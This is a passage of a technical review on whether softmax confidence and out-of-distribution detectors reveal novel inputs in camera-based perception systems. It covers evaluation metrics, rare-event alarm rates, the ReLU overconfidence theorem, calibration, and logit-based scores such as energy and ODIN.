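# Whether classifier confidence and out-of-distribution detection reveal novel inputs in perception systems

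## What is a novel input, and how is its detection measured?

A perception system turns sensor readings into a description that a machine can act on, such as that there is a car ahead or that the lane bends left. Systems that work from camera images mostly rely on neural networks, which developers train on a fixed collection of labelled pictures. No collection includes everything a system might encounter. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to recognise inputs unlike those in the collection, so that the system can slow down, hand control to a person or at least give its output less weight. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017 and groups OOD detection with anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and outlier detection, which have much the same aim but define the task slightly differently.

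### From camera image to action

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, divide the work of an autonomous machine into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. The camera supplies a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A network passes that grid through many layers of arithmetic, and each layer produces a new set of numbers from the last. The vector that comes out just before the final layer holds the network's features, in which pictures of similar things tend to lie close together. The final layer converts the features into one raw score for each trained class. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax then exponentiates every logit and divides by the total:

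p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a network has three classes and produces logits of 4 for car, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for cyclist. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so softmax yields probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The label is "car", and the softmax confidence is the largest probability, 0.936. The three probabilities add up to one for any input, so the confidence can be high even when the object is not a car, pedestrian or cyclist.

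The label then feeds into a decision. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a highway-driving system in which one component draws boxes around vehicles and another finds the lanes. A neural classifier uses both results to pick the box of the car in front, or a special class if there is none. The system's driving speed depends on this choice, and the classifier cannot choose a vehicle that the first component did not box.

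Classification, as in the three-class example, gives one label to a whole image. Object detection draws boxes and gives each a label and a score. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel. These differences determine what a novelty warning can attach to. An unknown object, one whose class was absent from the detector's training, may get no box and therefore no score to inspect. Segmentation gives every pixel a label, but the label can be absurd. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a tiger in a street scene that a strong segmentation network labeled "person" with high confidence.

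### Familiar and unfamiliar, near and far

An input is in-distribution, or familiar, if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines shift using the joint distribution P(X,Y) of images X and labels Y. If P(X,Y) is the same in training and in use, there is no shift. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X), the correct label for a given image, stays the same. Under semantic shift, the content changes so that none of the trained labels is correct. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives a driving example of each. For a system that learned to recognise cars by day, night is a covariate shift because a car is still a car, although the system may recognise it less well. A bicycle is a semantic shift because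 "car" is not a correct label for it.

Formal definitions of semantic shift do not quite agree. Wang and colleagues first define it as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) held fixed, whereas Yang and colleagues point out that new labels come with new images, so P(X) changes too. The second view seems closer to practice, since a new class such as bicycles looks different from a known class such as cars. Wang and colleagues then propose a more workable scheme, in which some attributes of an image determine its category and others can vary without changing it.

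Most research on OOD detection targets semantic shift and treats covariate shift as something the classifier should handle. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, therefore counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a classifier trained to recognize dogs. But Yang and colleagues also give a broader definition, under which OOD inputs are those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For example, the developer of a medical classifier might well want it to reject any image from an unfamiliar scanner.

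Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the training classes. Those that resemble them are called near OOD, and those that look very different are called far OOD. For a network trained on cars and vans, an auto-rickshaw is near and a photograph of a beach is far. Benchmarks draw this line inconsistently. The first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near sets as having only semantic shift and far sets as also having an obvious change of style. Version 1.5 still groups test sets by content for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so Zhang and colleagues sort its test sets by how well existing detectors do on them. This makes the finding that near OOD is harder than far OOD on ImageNet partly true by construction. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this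 split.

### Novel relative to what?

An input is novel only relative to a training set and someone's choice of which differences count. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, go further and argue that asking whether an input is novel makes sense only as a comparison between two distributions, the familiar one and a specified alternative. They argue that appealing to "semantics" cannot replace specifying the alternative, because semantics is hard to define rigorously.

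In road datasets, the definition of novelty changes which objects count as anomalies. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, built a benchmark around Cityscapes, a collection of labelled European street scenes. They count an object as anomalous if it fits none of the Cityscapes class definitions, so a car in a colour absent from training is not an anomaly, though other researchers would call it one. In LostAndFound, an earlier dataset, children and bicycles count as anomalies even though both occur in the Cityscapes training images. The boundaries between classes are also fuzzy, as Chan and colleagues illustrate with cars, vans and rickshaws. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, describe a known object seen from a new viewpoint, which departs from the training distribution but is not novel in any ordinary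 sense.

The division between content and appearance depends on the label set. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that beach and snow are backgrounds in many datasets but labels in ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. The paper treats shifts in both content and appearance as matters of degree, and likens the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains make a heap.

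Safety engineers also judge inputs against the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which they designed the system. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, while a rare European sign with only a handful of training images is inside the domain but outside what the network learned. Both may be novel to the network, but the rare sign calls for more training data and the Chinese sign perhaps for a rule against driving in China.

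### Three questions to keep apart

An alarm about an input might indicate whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the system's output on it will be wrong, or whether it comes from a real object.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) distinguished unfamiliar inputs from errors and tested detection of each. Estimating whether an output is wrong is called failure prediction. Unfamiliarity and error overlap, because a classifier has no correct label to give an object from a new class. But a network can also miss an ordinary pedestrian in ordinary light, which is a failure on a familiar input, or correctly label a car through fog thicker than any in its training images. Both are even less closely related to whether the vehicle acts sensibly, since a car that labels a tiger "person" and brakes has taken a sensible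 action despite the wrong label.

Whether a real object exists is also a separate question from whether the input is novel. If a projector casts an image of a pedestrian onto the road, the image may look entirely familiar and the label "pedestrian" may describe it well, even though nobody is standing there.

The confusion arises easily because the same formula is used for more than one purpose. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) shows that the formula for AUROC, a standard metric, is the same for misclassification and for OOD inputs except in what the evaluator marks as a positive case. An AUROC of 0.9 therefore means little unless the reader knows what was counted as positive. In *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, Techapanurak and Okatani (2021) describe two situations that call for different measurements.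 When somebody points a dog-breed app at a sofa, the app should recognise that the input is irrelevant. When an outdoor surveillance camera ages and its pictures slowly deteriorate, the operator wants to know whether accuracy has fallen, and can use many pictures to find out.

### Scores and thresholds

Nearly every detector computes an OOD score for each input, with higher values for less familiar inputs, and flags the input when the score reaches a threshold. The score can be, for example, one minus the softmax confidence. A runtime monitor is a component that applies such a test while the system operates and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback.

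The table below gives invented scores for 20 familiar and 5 unfamiliar images.

| OOD score | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0 |

With the threshold at 0.75, the detector accepts 19 of the 20 familiar images, or 95%. It flags two of the five unfamiliar images and accepts the other three. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, which here is 60%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would flag four of the five unfamiliar images, but would also flag four familiar ones.

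FPR95 stands for the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but papers differ on which images count as positive. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat familiar images as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar images as positive, as do road-scene benchmarks such as *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024). Their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. With the table's scores, catching at least 95% of the five unfamiliar images means catching all five, which also flags 10 of the 20 familiar images. The same detector therefore scores 50% by this definition and 60% by the first. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection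 performance*, found papers using each definition and some that never state which they use. One practical advantage of Liang and colleagues' definition is that its threshold depends only on familiar images, which a developer already has.

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. It is also the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, which gives it its name. The 20 familiar and 5 unfamiliar images in the table form 100 pairs. The unfamiliar image at 0.95 scores higher than all 20 familiar ones, the image at 0.80 scores higher than 19, the two at 0.60 score higher than 16 each, and the last scores higher than 10. The unfamiliar image therefore scores higher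 in 81 of the 100 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.81.

A deployed system, however, needs a fixed threshold, which its developers must choose without knowing what kinds of unfamiliar input it will receive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two detectors built for CIFAR-10, each with its threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images. One detector missed 4% of images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of everyday objects, and 51% of house-number photographs. The other missed 14% and 5%, respectively, so neither was better on both sets. A developer who had tested the first detector only on everyday objects would not have learned that it missed about half of the house-number photographs.

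Average precision depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the alarms catch. Average precision averages the precision at each step down the ranking where recall rises, weighted by the size of the rise. It is 0.60 for the table's scores, against roughly 0.20 for a random ranking, which is the share of images that are unfamiliar. If there were 2,000 familiar images with the same spread of scores, AUROC would stay at 0.81 and FPR95 at 60%, but average precision would drop to about 0.21, almost all of it due to the one unfamiliar image at the top of the ranking.

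Blum and colleagues rank methods by average precision because of that sensitivity. One of their test sets contains about 45 million unfamiliar pixels among 1.8 billion familiar ones. The same sensitivity makes scores from different datasets hard to compare. Anomalous pixels make up 13.8% of the anomaly images that Chan and colleagues assembled, but obstacle pixels make up only 0.12% of their obstacle images. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that AUROC is a poor guide when the two classes differ greatly in frequency. Many image benchmarks nonetheless contain a far larger share of novel inputs than roads do, and Shafaei and colleagues deliberately used an even split between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

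### When novelty is rare

A hypothetical but plausible example shows how the rarity of novel inputs affects detection. A camera takes ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and 1 frame in 10,000 is novel. The threshold accepts 95% of familiar frames, and FPR95 is 60%.

An average hour contains 3.6 novel frames and about 35,996 familiar ones. The monitor flags 40% of the novel frames, or about 1.4, and 5% of the familiar ones, or about 1,800, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is for a novel frame.

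Bayes' rule, which Zhang and Wischik write out for this problem, gives the same result and shows where it comes from. A novel frame is eight times as likely as a familiar one to set off the alarm (40% against 5%), so an alarm raises the odds of novelty from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,250. Even a monitor that caught every novel frame at this threshold would still raise 1,800 false alarms an hour, and only 0.2% of its alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right while the monitor still caught 1.4 novel frames an hour, it could wrongly flag only about 4 familiar frames in 100,000. Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to state the requirement for a detector as a specific false positive rate at a specific true positive rate. That is sound advice, but engineers can tell little about the burden of alarms from those two rates without an estimate of how often novelty occurs.

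Unlike the frames in the example, real frames are not independent, because successive frames show almost the same scene. One odd shadow may cause thirty false alarms in a row, and the hour's novel frames may all show a single object that was visible for a third of a second. It therefore makes more sense to count events than frames. *MarMot* (2023), a study of driving monitors, records only whether an alarm occurred in each recording, on the assumption that further alarms change nothing once the car has responded.

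Monitors can also pool evidence over time. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor for a 3D object detector and compares using one frame with using eight. At a setting that caught 95% of the target cases, using eight frames lowered the false-alarm rate from 82.6% to 77.4%. The gain was small, perhaps because neighbouring frames tend to repeat the same mistake.

Counting events leaves the same problem. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) evaluates a monitor that warns when a planned path leads towards a collision. With one false-alarm event allowed every two minutes, the monitor detected between 34% and 54% of collision episodes, depending on the planner. The test set held 50 minutes of driving, which was too short to measure a rate of one false alarm an hour.

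How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the work or harm each one causes. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) describes a false-alarm budget for a fleet, because somebody has to process every detection. Its best-performing monitor had an AUROC of 0.86 but caught only 27% of anomalies at a 1% false-alarm rate. For robots, *RESCUE* (2026) calculates the false-alarm rate at which the interventions triggered by a failure monitor do as much harm as good. This break-even rate was 1.01% for one robot-control model and 0.45% for another. The monitor was set for a nominal 5%, but its actual false-alarm rates were 7.25% and 7.04%.

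## Why can a classifier be confident about something it has never seen?

Softmax confidence is a convenient signal for detecting novel inputs because a classifier computes it anyway. It often drops when a picture shows something absent from training, but neither the softmax formula nor the usual training guarantees this. For a large family of networks, confidence provably approaches 100% on inputs sufficiently far from the training data.

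### What the softmax formula leaves out

If z_k is the largest logit, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(z_k) gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠k} exp(z_j − z_k))

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose one image produces logits of 8, 2 and 1 for car, pedestrian and cyclist, and another produces 2, −4 and −5. "Car" leads by 6 and 7 in both cases, so the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^−6 + e^−7), or about 99.7%, for both images. The probabilities don't show that every logit is 6 lower for the second image, and neither does anything computed from them alone, such as entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. It seems plausible that unfamiliar objects tend to produce low logits for every class. If so, softmax discards evidence that an object is unfamiliar, which is why some detectors use the logits directly.

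Softmax also makes the probabilities of the known classes add up to one, so it cannot assign any probability to "none of these". With three classes, the confidence cannot fall below one third, and it gets that low only when all three logits are equal. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the exponential function grows so fast that minor changes in the logits cause large changes in the probabilities. If one logit is 3 higher than each of the other two, its class already gets 91%, so an auto-rickshaw that looks somewhat more like a car than like a pedestrian or a cyclist can be classified as a car with high confidence. A developer could add a fourth class for everything else, but would then have to choose training images for it, and the next new object might not resemble any of them.

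### The ReLU theorem

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs can get worse with distance from the training data. Their theorem applies to networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed offsets. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is therefore a single linear formula, logits = Vx + a, where x is the image as a list of numbers, V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a list of offsets. Each pattern of on and off units holds within one flat-sided region of input space, and there are finitely many regions.

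Multiplying x by a growing number α moves it outward along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never re-enter it, and because there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one. Within that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The logit with the largest slope overtakes the others and its lead keeps growing, so every exponential in the confidence formula shrinks towards zero and the confidence tends to 1. For example, with two classes whose logits are 0.3α and 0.1α, the confidence is 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50.

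The proof requires that no two rows of V be identical in any region, since two logits with the same row would stay a fixed distance apart. Hein and colleagues call this a very weak condition and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network breaking it. The result holds for almost every direction, and the exceptions are those in which two logits tie for the steepest slope. It covers convolutional layers, residual layers and the common forms of pooling. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't help, because it makes the slopes shallower but one of them is still the steepest.

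Softmax alone does not produce this behaviour. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, an older design in which each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, the bumps fade away, so the logits approach zero and the probabilities even out, as one would want. The theorem covers only ReLU and its close relatives, a limit that *Exactness at Inference* (2026) says people often overlook.

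Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the argument to methods that many researchers expected to do better, including ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with different units switched off at random. They considered four measures of uncertainty: the softmax confidence, the variance of the predictions, the entropy of the average prediction, and mutual information, which is the part of that entropy due to disagreement among the networks. They showed that all four measures settle at a fixed level as a single input value grows without limit, assuming that V has no zero entries in the region the input finally reaches in each network.

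The theorem rules out an uncertainty score that keeps rising as inputs get stranger, but the score could still level off above the alarm threshold. If one member of a two-network ensemble tends towards 100% "car" and the other towards 100% "cyclist", the average stays at 50% each however far out the input goes, and a monitor could flag it at any distance. Ulmer and Cinà accept that detection could succeed when the networks are diverse enough, but add that it often fails in practice. In their experiments on a two-dimensional toy dataset, several methods produced large open areas of constant certainty, and an ensemble trained to keep its members different did so less. The result is stronger for a single network, whose confidence goes to 1 if the column of V for the growing input also has no repeated entries.

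### Why calibration does not help with novelty

Engineers have a standard way to make confidence more honest. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, for every value p,

P(the label is correct | confidence = p) = p

so that of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence, about 80 are right. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the evaluator sorts test images into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of images. If 600 images have a gap of 5 percentage points and 400 have a gap of 10, the ECE is 7%.

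Guo and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. They attribute this to training, which keeps raising a large network's confidence even after it classifies nearly all its training images correctly, because higher confidence can still reduce the training loss.

They recommend temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the logits of 4, 1 and 0 from the first softmax example become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 93.6% to 73.6%. The logits stay in the same order, so the predicted labels don't change. The developer picks the T that best fits a set of labelled images held out from training. On the CIFAR-100 network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. The method still works well, and *Target-Agnostic Calibration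 under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports a drop from 4.2% to 1.1% for a network on familiar CIFAR-10 images.

Calibration describes an average over images from a particular source, and Guo and colleagues state that they assume the training, validation and test images all come from the same distribution. Suppose a calibrated network labels 1,000 familiar images at 90% confidence and gets 900 right. If the network also labels 1,000 pictures of unknown objects at 90% confidence, none of those labels can be right, so its accuracy at that confidence falls to 45%. The network is still calibrated on the familiar images, but that calibration gave no information about the unknown ones.

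Calibration doesn't require a network to distinguish one input from another. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier could return the overall class frequencies for every input and be perfectly calibrated. Its confidence would be the same for every input, so it couldn't be used to detect novel ones.

No temperature T can calibrate the classifier's confidence on unknown objects. The label is always wrong, so a calibrated confidence would be zero, but raising T can only lower the confidence towards one divided by the number of classes. Temperature scaling also gives the earlier pair of images, with logits of (8, 2, 1) and (2, −4, −5), the same confidence as each other at every T.

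Under covariate shift, each input still has a correct label, so researchers can measure whether a classifier stays calibrated. Ovadia and colleagues applied 80 distortions, such as blur at several strengths, to CIFAR-10 images. After temperature scaling, the median expected calibration error across the distortions was 4.9%, but for the worst quarter of them it was 18% or more. Without scaling, these figures were 12.7% and 28.8%, so scaling reduced the miscalibration but left much of it. An ensemble of ten networks did better, at 3.7% and 11%.

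Results from 2026 are less favorable to temperature scaling. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite-image networks using temperatures fitted on clear images. Under simulated cloud, average ECE rose from 40.0% to 40.3% for models pretrained on Earth observation data and from 24.1% to 25.1% for general-purpose models. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on chest X-rays from one dataset and applied them to another. The fitted temperatures were below 1, which sharpens the probabilities. ECE changed little and inconsistently, but confidence in wrong diagnoses rose systematically.

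But overconfidence under this kind of shift is not inevitable. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that newer designs, notably Vision Transformers, were well calibrated even on some shifted images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, several of them medical. They found that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on very broad data) were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Adding some unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration set also improved the calibration of single models under shift, but often worsened it on familiar images. All these findings concern images whose correct label is one the classifier can choose. Better calibration makes confidence a better guide to error in fog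 or on a new scanner, but these findings don't show what happens with a new kind of object.

### The baseline that works better than it should

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether softmax confidence could detect novelty, although the arguments so far imply that it should be nearly useless for this. Their results made it the baseline for nearly every later method. They trained one network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and others on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then checked how well confidence separated the familiar test images from various unfamiliar ones.

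| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Mean confidence on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 77% |
| MNIST | Handwritten characters | 0.96 | 86% |
| MNIST | Typeface characters | 0.85 | 92% |
| MNIST | Greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.95 | 87% |
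| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 91% |

The digit network was on average 91% confident about random noise, which is absurd as a probability of being right. Yet the AUROC on that noise was 0.90, because AUROC depends only on ranking and real digits score higher still. A similar digit network trained by Hein and colleagues averaged 99.1% on real digits. So 91% was a low score for the first network, and a monitor with its threshold at, say, 97% could use it to help detect the noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel likewise called the probability misleading in isolation but useful for comparison.

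The tests of error detection gave similar results. The AUROCs were 0.97, 0.93 and 0.87 on the three datasets, and the networks' mean confidence on the images they misclassified was 86%, 80% and 66%.

The high numbers should be read cautiously, because scenes, noise and digits differ obviously from small photographs of objects, and a decade later such pairs count as easy. The paper's weakest result came from language, where the unfamiliar material closely resembled the familiar. A network trained to tag parts of speech in newspaper text was 93% confident on average about words from weblogs, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

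### How a deep network can lower its confidence by accident

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, set out to explain why the baseline works at all. They cite AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.99 for plain softmax confidence across many datasets and networks, and note that methods designed to capture uncertainty usually add only 0.01 to 0.05. Their account starts from the last layer, which computes the logit for class i as

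z_i = |h| · |w_i| · cos θ_i

Here h is the image's feature vector, w_i is the weight vector for class i, and θ_i is the angle between them. The logit is large only if h is long and points in the direction of w_i.

A classifier's confidence on unfamiliar images depends partly on where its class directions lie. Training spreads these directions almost evenly and clusters the images of each class along its own direction, because that arrangement minimises the loss. An even spread leaves plenty of space between the clusters, where confidence is low. To test whether the arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three MNIST digits, used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images, and in some runs froze the last layer in an ideal or bad arrangement. The AUROC was 0.986 when the network learned its own arrangement, 0.989 when they froze it in the ideal one, and between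 0.70 and 0.74 for the three bad ones. Accuracy on digits was at least 99.2% in every case, so networks that classify digits about equally well can differ widely in how well they detect clothing.

The rest of the explanation is that a deep network acts as a filter. Its layers learn to respond to patterns that distinguish the trained classes, such as the strokes of a digit, and a picture of a shirt contains few of those patterns, in unusual combinations. Its features therefore tend to be short and to point in no class's direction, which brings the logits closer together. Short features have the same effect as a high temperature. With K classes and some simplifying assumptions, Pearce and colleagues arrive at

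confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−|h| · (1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

where θ is the angle to the nearest class. One of their digit images had features of length 9.0 and a cosine of 0.65, for which the formula gives 99.99%. A clothing image had a length of 1.5 and a cosine of 0.25, for which it gives 61%, and the network's actual confidence was 56%.

The mechanism is accidental, and it fails when an unfamiliar image happens to contain the right patterns. When Pearce and colleagues swapped the datasets and trained on clothing, one handwritten digit produced features of length 5.8 with a cosine of 0.56. A training item had a length of 5.4 and the same cosine, and the network's confidence in both was 100% to the precision shown. They also fed a digit classifier about 100 million random patterns of black and white pixels. The patterns that received the most confidence contained traces of digits,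 which supports the idea of a filter, but several received over 99.9% despite being mostly noise.

Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of failure matters. They trained networks on five standard image sets in turn, used the other four as unfamiliar images, and obtained a mean AUROC of 0.884 using entropy. Replacing entropy with a score that measures how dense the training examples are in that part of the feature space raised it to 0.926. They attribute the gain of 0.042 to images whose features lie far out in a region where the network is confident, as in the ReLU theorem, and to familiar images that are ambiguous between two trained classes. They attribute the remaining shortfall of 0.074 to overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images have the same features and no score computed from those features could separate them. The 0.074 is probably too high, since it includes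 any shortcomings of their density estimate, but it still suggests that the behaviour in the theorem is not the main cause of failure on ordinary images.

In networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, overlap nearly vanished and the mean AUROC using entropy was 0.995. But the test used images of satellite views, cancer tissue, pets, flowers and bean leaves, which are easy to tell apart. Pearce and colleagues warn that confidence may work less well when the unfamiliar images don't come from an arbitrary, unrelated dataset.

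### Does the theorem apply to photographs?

The theorem does not strictly apply to real images, because it lets α grow forever while pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. A photograph whose brightest value is 0.8 can become only 25% brighter before it stops being a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this. Pearce and colleagues go further, arguing that two-dimensional diagrams of confidence rising with distance have misled people about deep networks. The obvious way to make an outlier in two dimensions is to scale up a training example, which is a strange way to make one from a photograph.

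The theorem can matter in practice when an input has no upper limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) considers models that take a brain scan and a time as inputs, and reports that their predictions reach their limiting behaviour only a few years beyond the observed times.

Hein and colleagues tried the construction on images. They multiplied random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for a network trained on house numbers. After they clipped the results back to valid pixel values, confidence stayed above 95% in at least 98.7% of cases on every dataset. So networks can also be confident about meaningless images with valid pixel values, though these images are unusual. At a factor of 28, clipping sets about 96% of the values to their maximum, leaving an almost white picture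 with a few dark specks. The closest thing a camera would normally produce is a badly overexposed frame.

Hein and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training a second set of networks to give equal probability to every class on noise, including noise altered to raise the networks' confidence. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, mean confidence on ordinary noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible with ten classes, and on house numbers it fell from 80.0% to 26.3%. On CIFAR-100 photographs it stayed at 76.4%. Those photographs include wolves and buses, which look much like the dogs and trucks in CIFAR-10, and training on noise did not help the network tell them apart.

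## How do out-of-distribution detectors compute their scores?

The final layer discards part of the features when it computes the logits, and softmax then discards the logits' overall size. Many detectors try to recover the information lost in one of these steps. Most work on an already trained classifier without changing its labels. Others change the training, build a separate model of the training images, or use a much larger network. Many papers give the scores below with the opposite sign.

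### Scores from the logits

The simplest alternative to softmax confidence is the negative of the largest logit. The earlier logit vectors (8, 2, 1) and (2, −4, −5) both have a softmax confidence of 99.7%, but their maximum-logit scores are −8 and −2, so the second input counts as less familiar.

Maximum logit and softmax confidence also differ when classes tie. An image with logits of 8, 8 and 1 gets a softmax confidence of only 50%, although two trained classes fit it well, while its largest logit is still 8. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) starts from the observation that the two scores perform similarly on CIFAR-10, while maximum logit can do much better on ImageNet. Ties may explain this difference, since they should be common when many classes look alike, as ImageNet's dog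 breeds do.

The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced for this purpose, uses all the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

For the logits (8, 2, 1), the exponentials are 2,981, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 2,991. The natural logarithm of that sum is 8.0, so the energy is −8.0. For (2, −4, −5), the sum is 7.41 and the energy is −2.0. When one class dominates, the energy nearly equals the maximum-logit score. When K classes tie, the energy is lower than that score by log K, which is 6.9 for ImageNet's thousand classes, so evidence spread over several labels also lowers the energy.

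A short identity shows what softmax loses:

log(confidence) = E(x) + max_j z_j

A familiar input tends to have low energy and a high maximum logit, which largely cancel when added. Liu and colleagues report a network trained on CIFAR-10 whose confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

They also argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar images. This argument is incomplete because adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the training loss. A more likely reason energy works is the filtering that Pearce and colleagues describe, which gives unfamiliar images short feature vectors and therefore small logits.

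ODIN, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies softmax at a very high temperature (T), often 1,000. Raising T from 1 to 1,000 makes the confidence depend on the average gap between the top logit and all the others, instead of mostly on the gap between the top two. Suppose a photograph of a dog produces logits of 8 for dog, 5 for cat and −6 for truck, and an unfamiliar image produces 8, 4.3 and 4.3. At T = 1, softmax confidence is 95.3% for both. The average gaps are 8.5 and 3.7, so at T = 1,000 the confidence is 33.52% for the dog and 33.42% for the unfamiliar image, which is enough of a difference for a detector. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in their networks. A real dog photograph spreads out the lower logits because a dog resembles a cat much more than a truck, while an unfamiliar image leaves them closer together.

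ODIN's other step alters the image slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log S(x; T))

S is the softmax confidence at temperature T. The gradient ∇_x gives the effect of each pixel value on that confidence, and the formula moves every value by a small step ε in the direction that raises the confidence, producing the adjusted image x̃. The OOD score is 1 − S(x̃; T). For small steps, log S rises by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. That sum tends to be larger for familiar images, so their confidence tends to rise more, which widens the gap between their scores and those of novel images.

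Both settings need tuning. Liang and colleagues chose T from ten values and ε from 21, using 1,000 images held out from the same unfamiliar dataset they then tested on. A developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will appear has no such images. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little, but *Generalized ODIN* (2020) revised the search for ε so that it needs only familiar images.

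### Distances between features

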